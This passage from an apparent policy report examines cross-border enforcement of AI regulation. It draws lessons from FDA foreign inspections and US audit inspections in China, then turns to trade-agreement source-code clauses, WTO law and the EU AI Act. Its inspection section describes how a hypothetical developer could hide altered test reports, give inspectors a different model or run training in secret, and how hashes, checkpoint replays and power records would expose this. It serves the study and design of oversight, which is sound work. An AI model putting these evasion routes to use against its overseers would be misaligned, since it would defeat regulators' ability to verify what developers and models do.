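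Unannounced visits have since become a much larger share of the FDA's inspections in India and China. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) reported that the share had risen from 47% in fiscal 2025 to 87% so far in fiscal 2026 for its India office, and from 19% to 61% for its China office. In India the number of unannounced visits rose less sharply than the share. The office made 65 in fiscal 2025, out of 139 inspections, and 66 so far in fiscal 2026, out of 76, with part of the year still to go. An FDA official later confirmed that the agency made more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries in fiscal 2026 than the year before (RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*).

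Even an unannounced visit depends on the host government, which can refuse a visa. India and China admit FDA investigators partly because their drug industries earn a lot from American customers. A government that saw AI as a military asset might be less willing to let foreign inspectors in.

### When the country needs the product

Barring a factory's drugs is an easy decision if other factories make the same ones, but a much harder one if patients would go without. According to the GAO, 73% of the plants making active ingredients for the American market were overseas in March 2021, as were 52% of those making finished drugs.

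In December 2022 the FDA put a factory in Halol, India, on an import alert for poor manufacturing. The factory belonged to Sun Pharma, India's largest drug company. The agency exempted 14 of the factory's products, subject to conditions, to avoid shortages, so Sun could keep selling them in the United States.

A few weeks earlier, investigators had found torn-up and acid-soaked quality records at a factory run by another Indian company, Intas. The factory supplied about half of America's cisplatin, a common cancer drug. When Intas stopped production, hospitals had to ration the drug, and the FDA allowed imports of a Chinese version it had never approved. The agency later put the Intas factory on an import alert too, but exempted several of its medicines.

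The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2025 that the FDA had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans since 2013. They came from more than 20 foreign factories. The FDA often required extra testing before a company released a batch, but ProPublica found that the agency did not routinely test the drugs itself.

The exemptions were probably often right, because a cancer patient may be better off with a drug from a badly run factory than with none. But they make the sanction weakest against the companies with the most market power, and these companies know it. The exemptions covered factories with poor quality, and the FDA might be less forgiving towards one that refused inspection altogether.

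An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if hospitals or banks in its country relied on Lindgate's model and could not replace it quickly. Several companies now offer comparable models, so users usually depend on one only because switching takes time and money. The regulator could reduce the problem in advance by requiring important users to have a tested alternative.

### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

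The refusals the FDA faces come mostly from companies, but in China the state itself refused the accounting board's inspections. Congress created the board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Foreign firms that audit these companies must also register with the board and accept inspections. Firms in mainland China and Hong Kong registered, but for more than a decade the Chinese authorities kept the board from inspecting their work fully, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York during that time.

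Congress lost patience in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, turned out to have invented more than $300 million of sales. That December, it passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which banned trading in a company's shares in the United States if a foreign government's position had prevented the board from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

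The law put pressure on people who could influence the Chinese government, because more than 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, stood to lose their American listings. An audit firm in Shanghai could not have changed the government's policy alone.

In December 2021 the board formally found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. It reached an agreement with the Chinese authorities on 26 August 2022, about 20 months after the law passed. The agreement let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting those authorities, see complete audit papers, keep the information it needed, and interview staff directly. More than 30 board employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its finding, which removed the immediate threat of delisting.

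The inspectors found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they examined. They had picked risky audits on purpose, so this rate is a poor guide to Chinese auditing in general, but the findings suggest that the inspectors had real access. In November 2023 the board fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million, partly because staff at two of them had cheated on training exams.

Some companies avoided the inspections by delisting. Two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw their shares from New York, citing low trading volumes and the cost of compliance. Many observers suspected that Beijing did not want foreigners to see the companies' audit papers. If so, the threat of delisting gave inspectors access to the files of ordinary companies but not to those of the most sensitive companies.

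The board does not appear to have reversed its 2022 decision, though it can do so whenever China obstructs its work. Two political developments in the United States in 2025 made the arrangement look less secure. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, which raised the question of whether China would accept another inspector, but the Senate dropped the proposal. Two senior Republicans in Congress also asked regulators to delist 25 Chinese companies over alleged military links. China would have much less reason to keep admitting inspectors if its companies lost their listings anyway.

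Audit papers, which reveal one company's accounts, are also less sensitive than the parameters of a leading AI model, because anyone who copies the parameters has the model itself. China might therefore accept American accountants in Hong Kong and still refuse European AI inspectors in Hangzhou, where Chinese law already restricts the transfer of data to foreign authorities.

### What an inspection of an AI laboratory would need

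Suppose the AI Office hears that Lindgate released a model after a bad result in a biological-weapons test, and that a manager changed the report. To check this, inspectors would need access to the model, the training and testing records, the staff, and the computing logs. They could do much of the work from Brussels.

| Evidence | What inspectors can do remotely | What a visit adds |
|---|---|---|
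| Model | Run their own tests through a programming interface, including on a version without safeguards | Confirm that the model they tested is the one on Lindgate's servers |
| Training and testing records | Read reports, test results and internal messages that Lindgate sends | Search the original systems for records that Lindgate left out |
| Staff | Interview people by video | Speak to people in private, including some whom Lindgate did not suggest |
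| Computing logs | Compare declared training runs with cloud bills and electricity use | Count the chips and look for undeclared machines |

Ordinary access to a model shows how it responds to customers. It may not show what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards or trained it a little further. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that inspectors also need to examine a model's internal workings and documentation. Lindgate could arrange much of this access on a secure server without anyone travelling.

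It is harder to confirm that inspectors are testing the same model Lindgate's customers use, because Lindgate could give them a more careful one. Inspectors could send the same questions to both models and compare the answers, but they might miss a small change. A stronger check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if even one number in the file changes. An inspector at the data centre could watch Lindgate calculate the code for the model that serves customers and compare it with the code for the model under test.

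A test report is easy to edit. Lindgate could make later changes detectable by sending the AI Office a hash of its test results and logs every week. A hash is a code computed from a file, and it would not reveal the file's contents. If the AI Office later asked for the report from 3 March, it could recalculate the hash and see whether the file had changed since Lindgate sent the original hash. This would not detect a result that Lindgate falsified before sending the hash, or a test it never recorded.

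Yonadav Shavit proposed a further check in 2023, based on training records. A developer saves copies of its model during training. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training between them with the declared data, and checks whether the result matches closely enough. Repeating a few short stretches takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. This check can expose a false account of a run that the inspector knows about, but it cannot reveal a secret run.

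Electricity records can help inspectors detect secret training runs. Suppose Lindgate, a developer, says that its own data centre ran 10,000 H100 chips for 60 days and then stood idle for the rest of the quarter. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the chips would draw 14 megawatts and use roughly 20,000 megawatt-hours over the 60 days. If the power company billed Lindgate for 30,000 megawatt-hours that quarter, the extra 10,000 would be enough to run all the chips for another 30 days. Lindgate might have a good explanation, such as serving customers, but the inspectors would know to ask about the difference. If Lindgate rented its chips, the cloud company's records would be harder for Lindgate to falsify than its own.

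An engineer interviewed by video may have a manager sitting just out of view. FDA investigators have generally relied on the factory under inspection to provide translation, and a trial of independent interpreters in China had not begun by May 2024. An AI inspector in Hangzhou should bring an interpreter who understands machine learning. The inspector should also be able to promise staff that Lindgate is legally barred from punishing anyone for answering, though this would be difficult to enforce without help from the local government.

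An inspector can see less at an AI laboratory than at a drug factory. A drug inspector might find powder on the floor, but Lindgate can delete a file before an inspector gets past reception. A surprise visit is useful only if Lindgate has already had to store copies of its logs somewhere it cannot alter them. Physical security is an exception, because an inspector can see whether a door is locked or a visitor can walk into the server room.

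Remote checks should therefore come first, with visits for the cases they can't resolve. A short visit every year or two might be enough for a laboratory whose records are consistent. But the office would have to move much faster than the FDA did with Vikshara, because after a nine-month delay Lindgate might already have replaced the model the inspectors wanted to see.

### Would a foreign laboratory let inspectors in?

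No government seems to have tried to force an inspection of a leading AI laboratory abroad, so nobody knows yet whether a regulator could do it. American companies have let Britain's AI Security Institute test some models before release, which shows that they can work with a foreign government they trust. But those tests were voluntary, so it is hard to infer from them what a company would do if an inspector wanted to read messages about a suspected violation.

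The EU is also in a weaker position than the FDA. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company that withholds documents or access to a model, but it doesn't clearly give officials a right to visit an office in another country. Lindgate could refuse a visit and argue that it broke no rule. The EU could fix this by making consent to inspections a condition of sale, as American law in effect does for medicines.

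The AI Office could test whether inspections abroad are possible by asking one American and one Chinese laboratory, both with customers in Europe, for the same three-day visit to confirm a model's identity, inspect security, and interview ten employees. It should also ask each laboratory's government in writing whether it objects. The answers would show whether a company doesn't want inspectors or its government forbids them. A fine may persuade an unwilling company, but if its government forbids the visit, only pressure on that government or an agreement with it is likely to help.

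If both laboratories agreed, the AI Office would still need to find out whether they had shown inspectors everything or only what they chose to show. It could compare the inspectors' findings with cloud companies' records and former employees' accounts. If one refused, the important evidence would be the EU's response. A refusal without consequences would show other laboratories that they could refuse too. If the EU barred the laboratory's next model from Europe and the laboratory then agreed to an inspection, the EU would know that the company valued access to the European market more than keeping inspectors out.

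Lindgate's choice would depend on whether €150 million a year in European profit outweighed the risk of exposing its secrets and mistakes. Inspectors could lower that risk by working on Lindgate's own machines and taking away only their conclusions.

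## Whether trade agreements allow audits of foreign AI

A government may have promised in a trade agreement not to ask for access to a foreign laboratory's AI model, even if the laboratory may be willing to show it to inspectors. Since 2018, several large trade agreements have included a source-code clause, which bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of market access. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also limit what a country can require of foreign products and services.

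A carefully designed audit of foreign AI models would probably be lawful under most of these agreements. The bilateral deals the United States has negotiated since 2025 are the biggest obstacle, because they protect much more than source code and the US government can enforce them without a tribunal.

### Three versions of the source-code clause

Source code is the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Some governments, most notably China's, have faced complaints that they make foreign companies hand over code and other secrets in return for permission to do business. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) traces the source-code clauses in trade agreements to disputes over this practice, known as forced technology transfer.

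The table compares three agreements. Eleven Pacific countries, including Japan and Canada, signed the CPTPP in 2018, and the United Kingdom joined later. The USMCA covers the United States, Mexico and Canada. The third agreement is the EU's 2020 agreement with the United Kingdom.

| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 | USMCA, Article 19.16 | EU–UK agreement, Article 207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause protects | Source code of mass-market software, except software for critical infrastructure | Source code, and "an algorithm expressed in that source code" | Source code |
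| What governments may not do | Require access "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software | The same | Require access at all |
| Exception for investigations | None, though a government may require changes to the code | A regulator or court may obtain code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators enforcing laws on "public safety with regard to users online" may obtain code |
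| Exception for checks before sale | None | None separately | A certification procedure may qualify under the agreement's general or security exceptions |

The Pacific clause bars governments from demanding code only as a condition of importing, selling or using the software, so it may not apply to a regulator that asks for code after an accident. It otherwise looks the strictest, because it has no exception for investigations. The EU–UK clause, which Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* reproduces, is not limited to such conditions but has a longer list of exceptions. All three agreements also have security exceptions and general exceptions for purposes such as public order and health.

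Each source-code clause protects only software owned by a company from a partner country. Under the CPTPP, Canada cannot demand source code from a Japanese company as a condition of sale, but it can demand it from a Chinese company. Perhaps it could not if the Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore owned the software. RCEP, a large Asian trade agreement that includes China, has no source-code clause. Neither the United States nor China has an agreement with the EU that contains one, so no such clause restricts the AI Office when it asks OpenAI or DeepSeek for code.

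### Are model weights source code?

None of the three agreements defines source code. Jones, Collins and colleagues warn in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (2024) that computer scientists have no settled definition either, and that a tribunal could reasonably read the term to include algorithms, datasets and training data. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), ICPA's guide for companies that trade in North America, notes that the USMCA does not expressly address model weights or training data.

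The narrow reading of "source code" seems better for weights, because they are numbers produced by training and nobody writes them. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file, while the code that runs it may be only a few thousand lines. The USMCA also protects algorithms, but this doesn't change much, since the algorithm has to be in the source code and the weights are in a separate file. But a tribunal would also consider the clause's purpose, and a developer could argue that the clause is meant to protect secrets like weights. Training data is even further from the ordinary meaning of source code, although the programs that prepare the data are clearly covered.

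Irion argues that the clauses also cover programming interfaces, because those are written in source code too. If so, a government could not even insist on testing a model from the outside. This part of the argument looks weak, because an auditor who questions a model through an interface sees the model's answers but not the interface's code.

### The dispute over the clauses

Irion, alone and with Jones and colleagues, objects that the clauses can block independent audits. The exceptions mostly let regulators and courts obtain code. They do not mention private auditing firms, researchers or consumer groups, although the British government, for example, expects private firms to do much of the checking of AI systems.

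Critics also object that the clauses can block audits before a product goes on sale. Irion reads the USMCA's exception as covering individual cases of enforcement, usually after something has gone wrong, so a law requiring every product to pass a code review before sale would fall outside it. The government could not defend such a law by showing that it treats domestic companies the same way, because the clause bars the demand for code whether or not it discriminates.

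There is some evidence that the clauses have already influenced AI law. In April 2021 the European Commission's trade officials asked the colleagues drafting the AI Act to remove references to "full" access to source code and to bind auditors and authorities to confidentiality, so that the Act would match the EU–UK agreement. According to a Euractiv report that Most Favoured Nation quotes, the Commission made all the requested changes. The effect was fairly modest, since authorities could still see code when they needed it to check a high-risk system, and the final Act also lets the Commission request the source code of general-purpose models.

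*Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from the American technology industry group CCIA, defends the clauses as a safeguard against regulators who use licences or certificates to extract valuable secrets, which could then reach competitors. It adds that regulators can still obtain code for a specific investigation or inspection. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts the protection of source code and algorithms among the USMCA's most important digital commitments.

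Jones and colleagues reply that the governments that force companies to disclose secrets have not signed these clauses. They add that companies normally cannot invoke the clauses themselves, and that existing treaties already require countries to protect trade secrets. These are good points, but China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021 and would have to accept that agreement's clause if the members let it in. Trade-secret law also mostly helps a company after someone has misused its secret, which may be too late for the weights of a leading model.

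The Volkswagen emissions scandal can support either side of the debate. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, cites the company's cheating software as a reason for governments to review code before a product is sold. A review might have caught the cheating before Volkswagen sold millions of cars. But researchers first noticed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, and others found the code during the investigation that followed. The USMCA's exception would allow that kind of investigation.

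Better wording could meet most of the concerns on each side. Britain's digital trade agreement with Ukraine lets regulators, courts and a "designated conformity assessment body" obtain source code, and requires safeguards against leaks. It also drops the word "specific", which makes routine checks before sale easier to defend. Jones and colleagues would go further and cover any assessment done by a regulator or on its behalf, to avoid disputes over whether a private auditor qualifies.

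### One audit rule under several agreements

Suppose Canada requires every developer, foreign or domestic, to let an approved private auditor examine the weights of its most capable models before release. The auditor works on the developer's own servers for two weeks, studies the model's internal activity, and trains it a little further to see whether dangerous abilities appear. Lindgate, a foreign developer, wants its government to complain, but whether the complaint would succeed depends on Lindgate's nationality.

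If Lindgate were American, the USMCA would apply. Canada's best argument is that weights are not source code, so the clause doesn't cover them. If a panel disagreed, the audit would clearly be a condition of sale, and Canada would need the exception. It could argue that each audit is a specific "examination" of one model, a word that doesn't require officials to suspect a violation first. The private auditor is a bigger problem, because the exception lets Canada require companies to provide code "to the regulatory body". Canada could reduce this risk by having its regulator hire the auditor and receive access in its own name.

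If Lindgate were Japanese, the CPTPP would apply. A chatbot with millions of users is probably mass-market software, while a model built for three banks might not be. Canada could again argue that weights are not source code. If it lost that argument, it would have to rely on the agreement's general or security exceptions, because the CPTPP has no exception for examinations.

If Lindgate were French, it would have no clause to rely on in Canada, but it would have one in Britain if Britain adopted the same rule. The EU–UK agreement lets a regulator require code without specifying who must receive it, so the use of a private auditor is less of a problem. The purpose of the audit might be a bigger problem, because the exception concerns the safety of "users online". That fits a test for manipulation better than a test for biological weapons, whose victims may never have used the model. Britain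 might have to defend the biological weapons tests under the general exceptions.

Indonesia would have the most trouble auditing Lindgate if Lindgate were American. The Indonesia–United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (2026) bars Indonesia from making American companies provide access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" to do business there. A model's weights are almost certainly proprietary knowledge, but the exception for investigations mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Read literally, the agreement would let Indonesia inspect the few thousand lines of code that run the model but not the 200 gigabytes of weights that determine most of its behaviour.

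Public Citizen's *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* warns that Indonesia's trade deal prevents Indonesian regulators and independent experts from reviewing algorithms and source code as a condition of market access. The deal does bar a blanket requirement, but regulators can still ask for code in a specific examination. The main text has no general exception for public order or health. Indonesia could still test a foreign model through its ordinary interface, and could demand more when its ministries buy a model, because the restriction does not apply to government procurement.

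### The same audit under WTO law

If Lindgate were Chinese, it would have no source-code clause to rely on in Canada, but China and Canada both belong to the WTO. A WTO panel would first have to decide whether the model is a good or a service. A model that Canadians use over the internet from a data centre in China is most likely a service, while one inside an imported robot is part of a good. A downloaded open-weight model could be either, because WTO members have discussed how to classify downloads since 1998 without agreeing.

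Canada's trade obligations depend partly on whether AI is classified as a good or a service. WTO members must generally treat foreign goods no less favourably than domestic ones, and their technical rules for goods must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate purpose such as safety. For services, members must generally treat all foreign countries alike, but they have to treat foreign companies as favourably as their own only in the sectors they have listed. Canada and most other rich countries listed computer services in the 1990s, and a WTO panel could well find that those commitments cover large language models, even though nobody had them in mind at the time.

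Canada's audit applies to every developer, which helps it meet equal-treatment rules, but its details could still make it discriminatory. If Canada approved only auditors with offices in Toronto, foreign companies would face extra costs. If it set the computing-power threshold just above what any Canadian company uses, only foreign companies would have to comply. Under the rules for trade in services, a panel would first ask whether the audit makes it harder for foreign companies to compete, and would consider Canada's reasons only under the exceptions.

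Those exceptions allow measures that are necessary to maintain public order or to protect human life or health. For trade in services, the public order exception applies only to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Large-scale cyberattacks would probably qualify, and a biological weapon threatens life, so audits for these risks would be easier to defend than an audit of a model's politeness.

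A panel decides whether the audit is necessary by weighing the importance of its purpose and its contribution to that purpose against how much it restricts trade. China could then propose a less restrictive alternative, such as testing through the ordinary interface. Canada would have to show that the alternative is not good enough or not realistically available. If researchers hid ten dangerous abilities in test models, and auditors with access to the weights found nine while auditors without access found five, Canada would have strong evidence that the alternative is not good enough. If both groups found nine, Canada would have trouble explaining why it needed the weights.

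Jones and colleagues cite legal scholars who advise regulators to demand source code only for systems that pose a high risk to public order, morals, life or health. An audit of only the most capable models, run on the developer's own servers, would be easier to defend than one that required Lindgate to send its weights to Ottawa. Irion adds that governments have not agreed on international standards for checking algorithms, which makes a defence riskier. A shared standard for testing frontier models would therefore help Canada defend its audits in court as well as conduct them.

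The WTO's security exceptions would probably do little to justify a routine audit of every new AI model because, apart from military supplies and nuclear materials, they mainly cover measures taken during war or another emergency in international relations. The exceptions in the CPTPP and the USMCA are broader, letting a government do what it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security. Canada might therefore find it easier to justify the audit on security grounds to Japan or the United States than to China, which belongs to neither agreement.

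### Shrimp, turtles and online betting

The audit examines work Lindgate did abroad. In the 1990s, many governments thought WTO rules did not allow a country to block imports because of how they were made. The *Shrimp–Turtle* case largely changed that view.

The United States required shrimp boats in its waters to use a device that lets sea turtles escape from nets, where they can drown, and it banned shrimp from countries without a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained about the ban. Shrimp caught without the device look and taste the same as any other shrimp, much as an untested AI model can look the same to a customer as a tested one.

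In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that conserving turtles was a legitimate reason for the ban. Because the turtles migrate and the species also live in American waters, the United States had a sufficient connection to how people fished elsewhere. But the Appellate Body ruled against how the United States had applied the law. American officials had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not negotiated seriously with the four complainants. They had given some Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants four months. They also required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the American one, and denied countries certification without giving them a proper hearing or written reasons.

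The United States kept the ban but agreed to accept comparably effective foreign programmes, gave countries more chance to respond, and tried to negotiate a treaty in the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia challenged the revised ban and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement.

*US–Gambling* shows how a similar defence can fail because of one domestic exemption. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with a large online betting industry, challenged American laws against remote gambling. The United States argued that it had never promised to open its market to gambling, but the Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that its old commitment on "other recreational services" covered gambling. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. The United States still lost,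 because it had not shown that its ban on remote betting on horse races applied to American companies as well as foreign ones.

Canada's audit has a stronger connection to Canada than the shrimp ban had to the United States, since the models are on sale to Canadians. For the audit to survive a trade challenge, Canada should accept foreign audits that are as effective as its own, give every country's developers the same amount of time to prepare, and provide written reasons and an appeal when a model fails. It should also try to negotiate common tests with the countries where developers are based. It could not exempt a Canadian laboratory on the grounds that the government had invested in it.

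Winning a WTO case doesn't guarantee that the losing government will change its policy. After losing a case brought by Antigua, the United States did not open its market to Antigua's betting companies. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate with $3.4 billion a year in trade measures, and in 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. A losing government can also block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which still has no judges. Canada, China, the EU, Japan and Britain, but not the United States, have set up a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves, so a case between Canada and China could reach a final decision.

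### What governments have agreed since 2023

American policy on source code has changed twice in three years. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for a source-code clause in the WTO's negotiations on electronic commerce. It wanted to keep its freedom to regulate technology, especially AI, according to an explanation quoted in Trew's *Digital trade, worker rights and privacy*. The text negotiators completed in 2024 had no such clause. In 2026, 67 WTO members adopted an interim route towards putting the agreement into effect, according to ICPA. ITIF calls the agreement much weaker than the USMCA's digital chapter.

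New Zealand has had doubts about source-code clauses for a different reason. A tribunal that hears Māori claims found that the CPTPP's digital rules, including its source-code clause, posed significant risks to Māori interests, and New Zealand left such a clause out of its trade agreement with Britain.

The Trump administration resumed demanding source-code clauses, in a broader form. In August 2026, CCIA reviewed "agreements on reciprocal trade" with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan, and found these clauses in all ten. All ten protect "other proprietary knowledge" as well as source code. Malaysia obtained the widest exceptions, including one for access to software in critical infrastructure. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their own legal procedures.

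These agreements have no independent panel to decide whether a country has broken the clause. If the United States thinks Indonesia has broken it, it should consult Indonesia when practicable, and can then act under American law. The agreement with Bangladesh explicitly allows the United States to restore higher tariffs. A good legal argument about the meaning of "proprietary knowledge" may therefore help these governments less than it would help Canada. According to *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (Jakarta Post, 2026), the technology clauses are likely to last even if the tariff provisions weaken after the US Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's tariffs.

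The USMCA's clause has not changed. According to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), the United States declined on 1 July 2026 to extend the agreement in its current form, but it remains in force until 2036, with a review every year. The three governments could use these reviews to clarify how the clause applies to AI. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review Oct 2025* (2025) calls for reworking the digital rules, while CSIS's *Reinforce, Don’t Reopen* favours keeping them. ICPA suggests that the governments could agree on a side letter that distinguishes between source code, weights and access for audits, but by October it had found no proposed text.

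No government appears to have brought a formal trade case against an AI audit rule, at the WTO or under a source-code clause. ICPA found no completed panel report on any part of the USMCA's digital chapter. One likely reason is that the EU, California and New York do not require an outside audit of each model before release, so there is very little to challenge yet. A government can also get another country's measure withdrawn without going to a tribunal, as the United States did with Canada's digital services tax.

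## Whether rules reach developers with no local sales or assets

Finally, Lindgate trained a model at home and published its weights, so Europeans could use the model without Lindgate selling anything in Europe. The EU AI Act can cover such a developer, but enforcing it is much harder. European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American company with no European business, more than €90 million and appear to have collected none of it. They have had better results with developers that wanted local users.

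Whether a rule applies to a developer and whether regulators can enforce it are separate questions. An open-weight developer with no local sales or assets may have clear duties that no regulator can enforce. A company like OpenAI has a large European business that regulators could penalize, but it is uncertain whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that only the company's own staff use.

### When an open-weight model is exempt

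The Act is lenient towards some open-weight models because publishing a model gives outsiders much of the information the law would otherwise require. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines add that the developer may not charge for the model or forbid commercial use. Meta's Llama licence would probably not qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

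A developer that qualifies does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not need an authorised representative either. Huxiu points out that it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The AI Office would have to enforce those two duties against a developer with no contact person in Europe.

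The exemptions end when a model poses systemic risk. Publishing the weights doesn't show whether the developer checked if the model could help with a cyberattack, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The Act's recitals give a similar reason for developers to notify the Commission early about models they plan to release openly. The developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk must therefore meet the same evaluation, incident-reporting and security requirements as the developer of any other model with systemic risk, and needs a representative.

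Huxiu uses 70 billion parameters as a rough sign that a model has crossed the threshold of 10^25 training operations. This is unreliable, because a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 24 trillion tokens of training data to get there. Many Chinese models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

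6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the threshold, so even a model of that size could qualify for the exemptions if its licence were free enough. Newer models are probably closer to the threshold or past it, but outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes the numbers.

A model below the threshold can still have weak safeguards. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, and CSIS's *DeepSeek* cites tests in which R1 was 11 times more vulnerable than OpenAI's o1 to producing harmful content. European officials told CSIS they feared a race to the bottom on basic safeguards. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, which would remove the exemptions.

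### From upload to a company's own servers

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou uploads a systemic-risk model to Hugging Face. A software company in Munich downloads it, adapts it to process insurance claims, and sells the resulting program to an insurer in Lyon, which runs the program on its own servers.

Uploading the model to a public repository makes the laboratory a provider under the EU AI Act, so it must meet the full set of duties. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists such uploads among the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the EU market.

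Hugging Face does not become a provider by storing the file. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, a host can become liable for illegal content that it knows about and leaves up. No court appears to have decided whether a model counts as illegal content when its developer skipped the required tests.

The Munich company is the provider of an AI *system*, the claims program. It becomes the provider of a modified *model* only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. If nobody outside Hangzhou knows how much the original used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on a billion tokens of old insurance claims takes about 2.4 × 10^20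 operations, roughly 14,000 times less. Even a company that exceeded the threshold would have duties only for its own changes, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

The insurer is a "deployer", and deployers have few duties unless the use is high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing life and health insurance but not processing claims.

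All this changes if the laboratory's licence clearly rules out use in the EU. Tencent, for example, has published models under a licence that does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Under such a licence, the Munich company would become the model's provider, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

| Company | Developer allows use in the EU | Developer clearly excludes the EU |
|---|---|---|
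| Laboratory in Hangzhou | Provider of the model, with all the duties for systemic risk | Generally not a provider |
| Hugging Face | Not a provider merely because it stores the file | The same |
| Software company in Munich | Provider of the claims program | Provider of both the program and the model |
| Insurer in Lyon | Deployer | Deployer, but possibly the model's provider if it downloads the model itself |

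The insurer's position in the last row depends on another example in the guidelines, in which using a model in internal processes can count as placing it on the market if those processes are essential to a service for other people.

A developer can therefore shift its duties to European companies by adding one sentence to its licence. This helps the AI Office in one way, because it can easily fine a company in Munich. But that company would have to summarise training data it has never seen. It could run its own safety tests but probably could not meet every duty without help from the developer in Hangzhou, so the exclusion works much like a ban for a law-abiding business.

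The developer would have trouble relying on the exclusion if it also sold European customers access to the same model. The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, and the Court of Justice could disagree.

People harmed by a defective product can also sue under a revised EU law, which covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If the Munich company sold a faulty program that injured someone, the victim could sue the company even if the fault lay in the Chinese model. The law covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so it would not help a customer whose insurance claim the program wrongly refused. It gives companies a reason to examine the models they build on, but only for harms that someone can trace to a product.

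### Which Chinese developers have signed up

None of the major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, has signed the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out ways to meet the AI Act's duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories at the start of August 2026, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed at all. Not signing does not violate the Act, because a company can prove its compliance in other ways.

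As of 18 November, the Chinese laboratories had still not signed the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, although the Chinese computer maker Lenovo had (European Commission, 2026). That code has little to do with testing for dangerous abilities.

No Chinese developer appears to have publicly named an authorised representative for its general-purpose models. This is weak evidence that none has appointed one, because Article 54, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request but does not require anyone to publish it. Some Chinese models may also be exempt from the requirement. Mätzler reports that the AI Office, in its August questions, assumed that providers had already appointed any representative they needed. The AI Office could remove the uncertainty by publishing a list of representatives.

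### Models that stay inside the developer

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases. It quotes OpenAI's report on the July attack on Hugging Face, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had already identified four readings of Article 2 that would bring internal use under the Act, and tested them against the main objections.

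The best argument for coverage probably comes from the Act's recitals. They exempt a company from the duties on models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. If an internal model writes and tests much of the code for ChatGPT, a lawyer could argue that it is essential to a product Europeans buy. A model that breaks into a European company's computers arguably also affects people's rights.

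Another argument depends on what counts as one model. The guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and treat the developer's later versions as the same model. If an internal version comes from the same run as a model already on sale in Europe, the duties may extend to it. A developer could avoid this by starting a new run for its internal work.

The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, which could include an in-house assistant for OpenAI's staff in Dublin. Covering such a system would achieve less than covering the model itself, because the duties to evaluate and secure the most capable models don't apply to systems.

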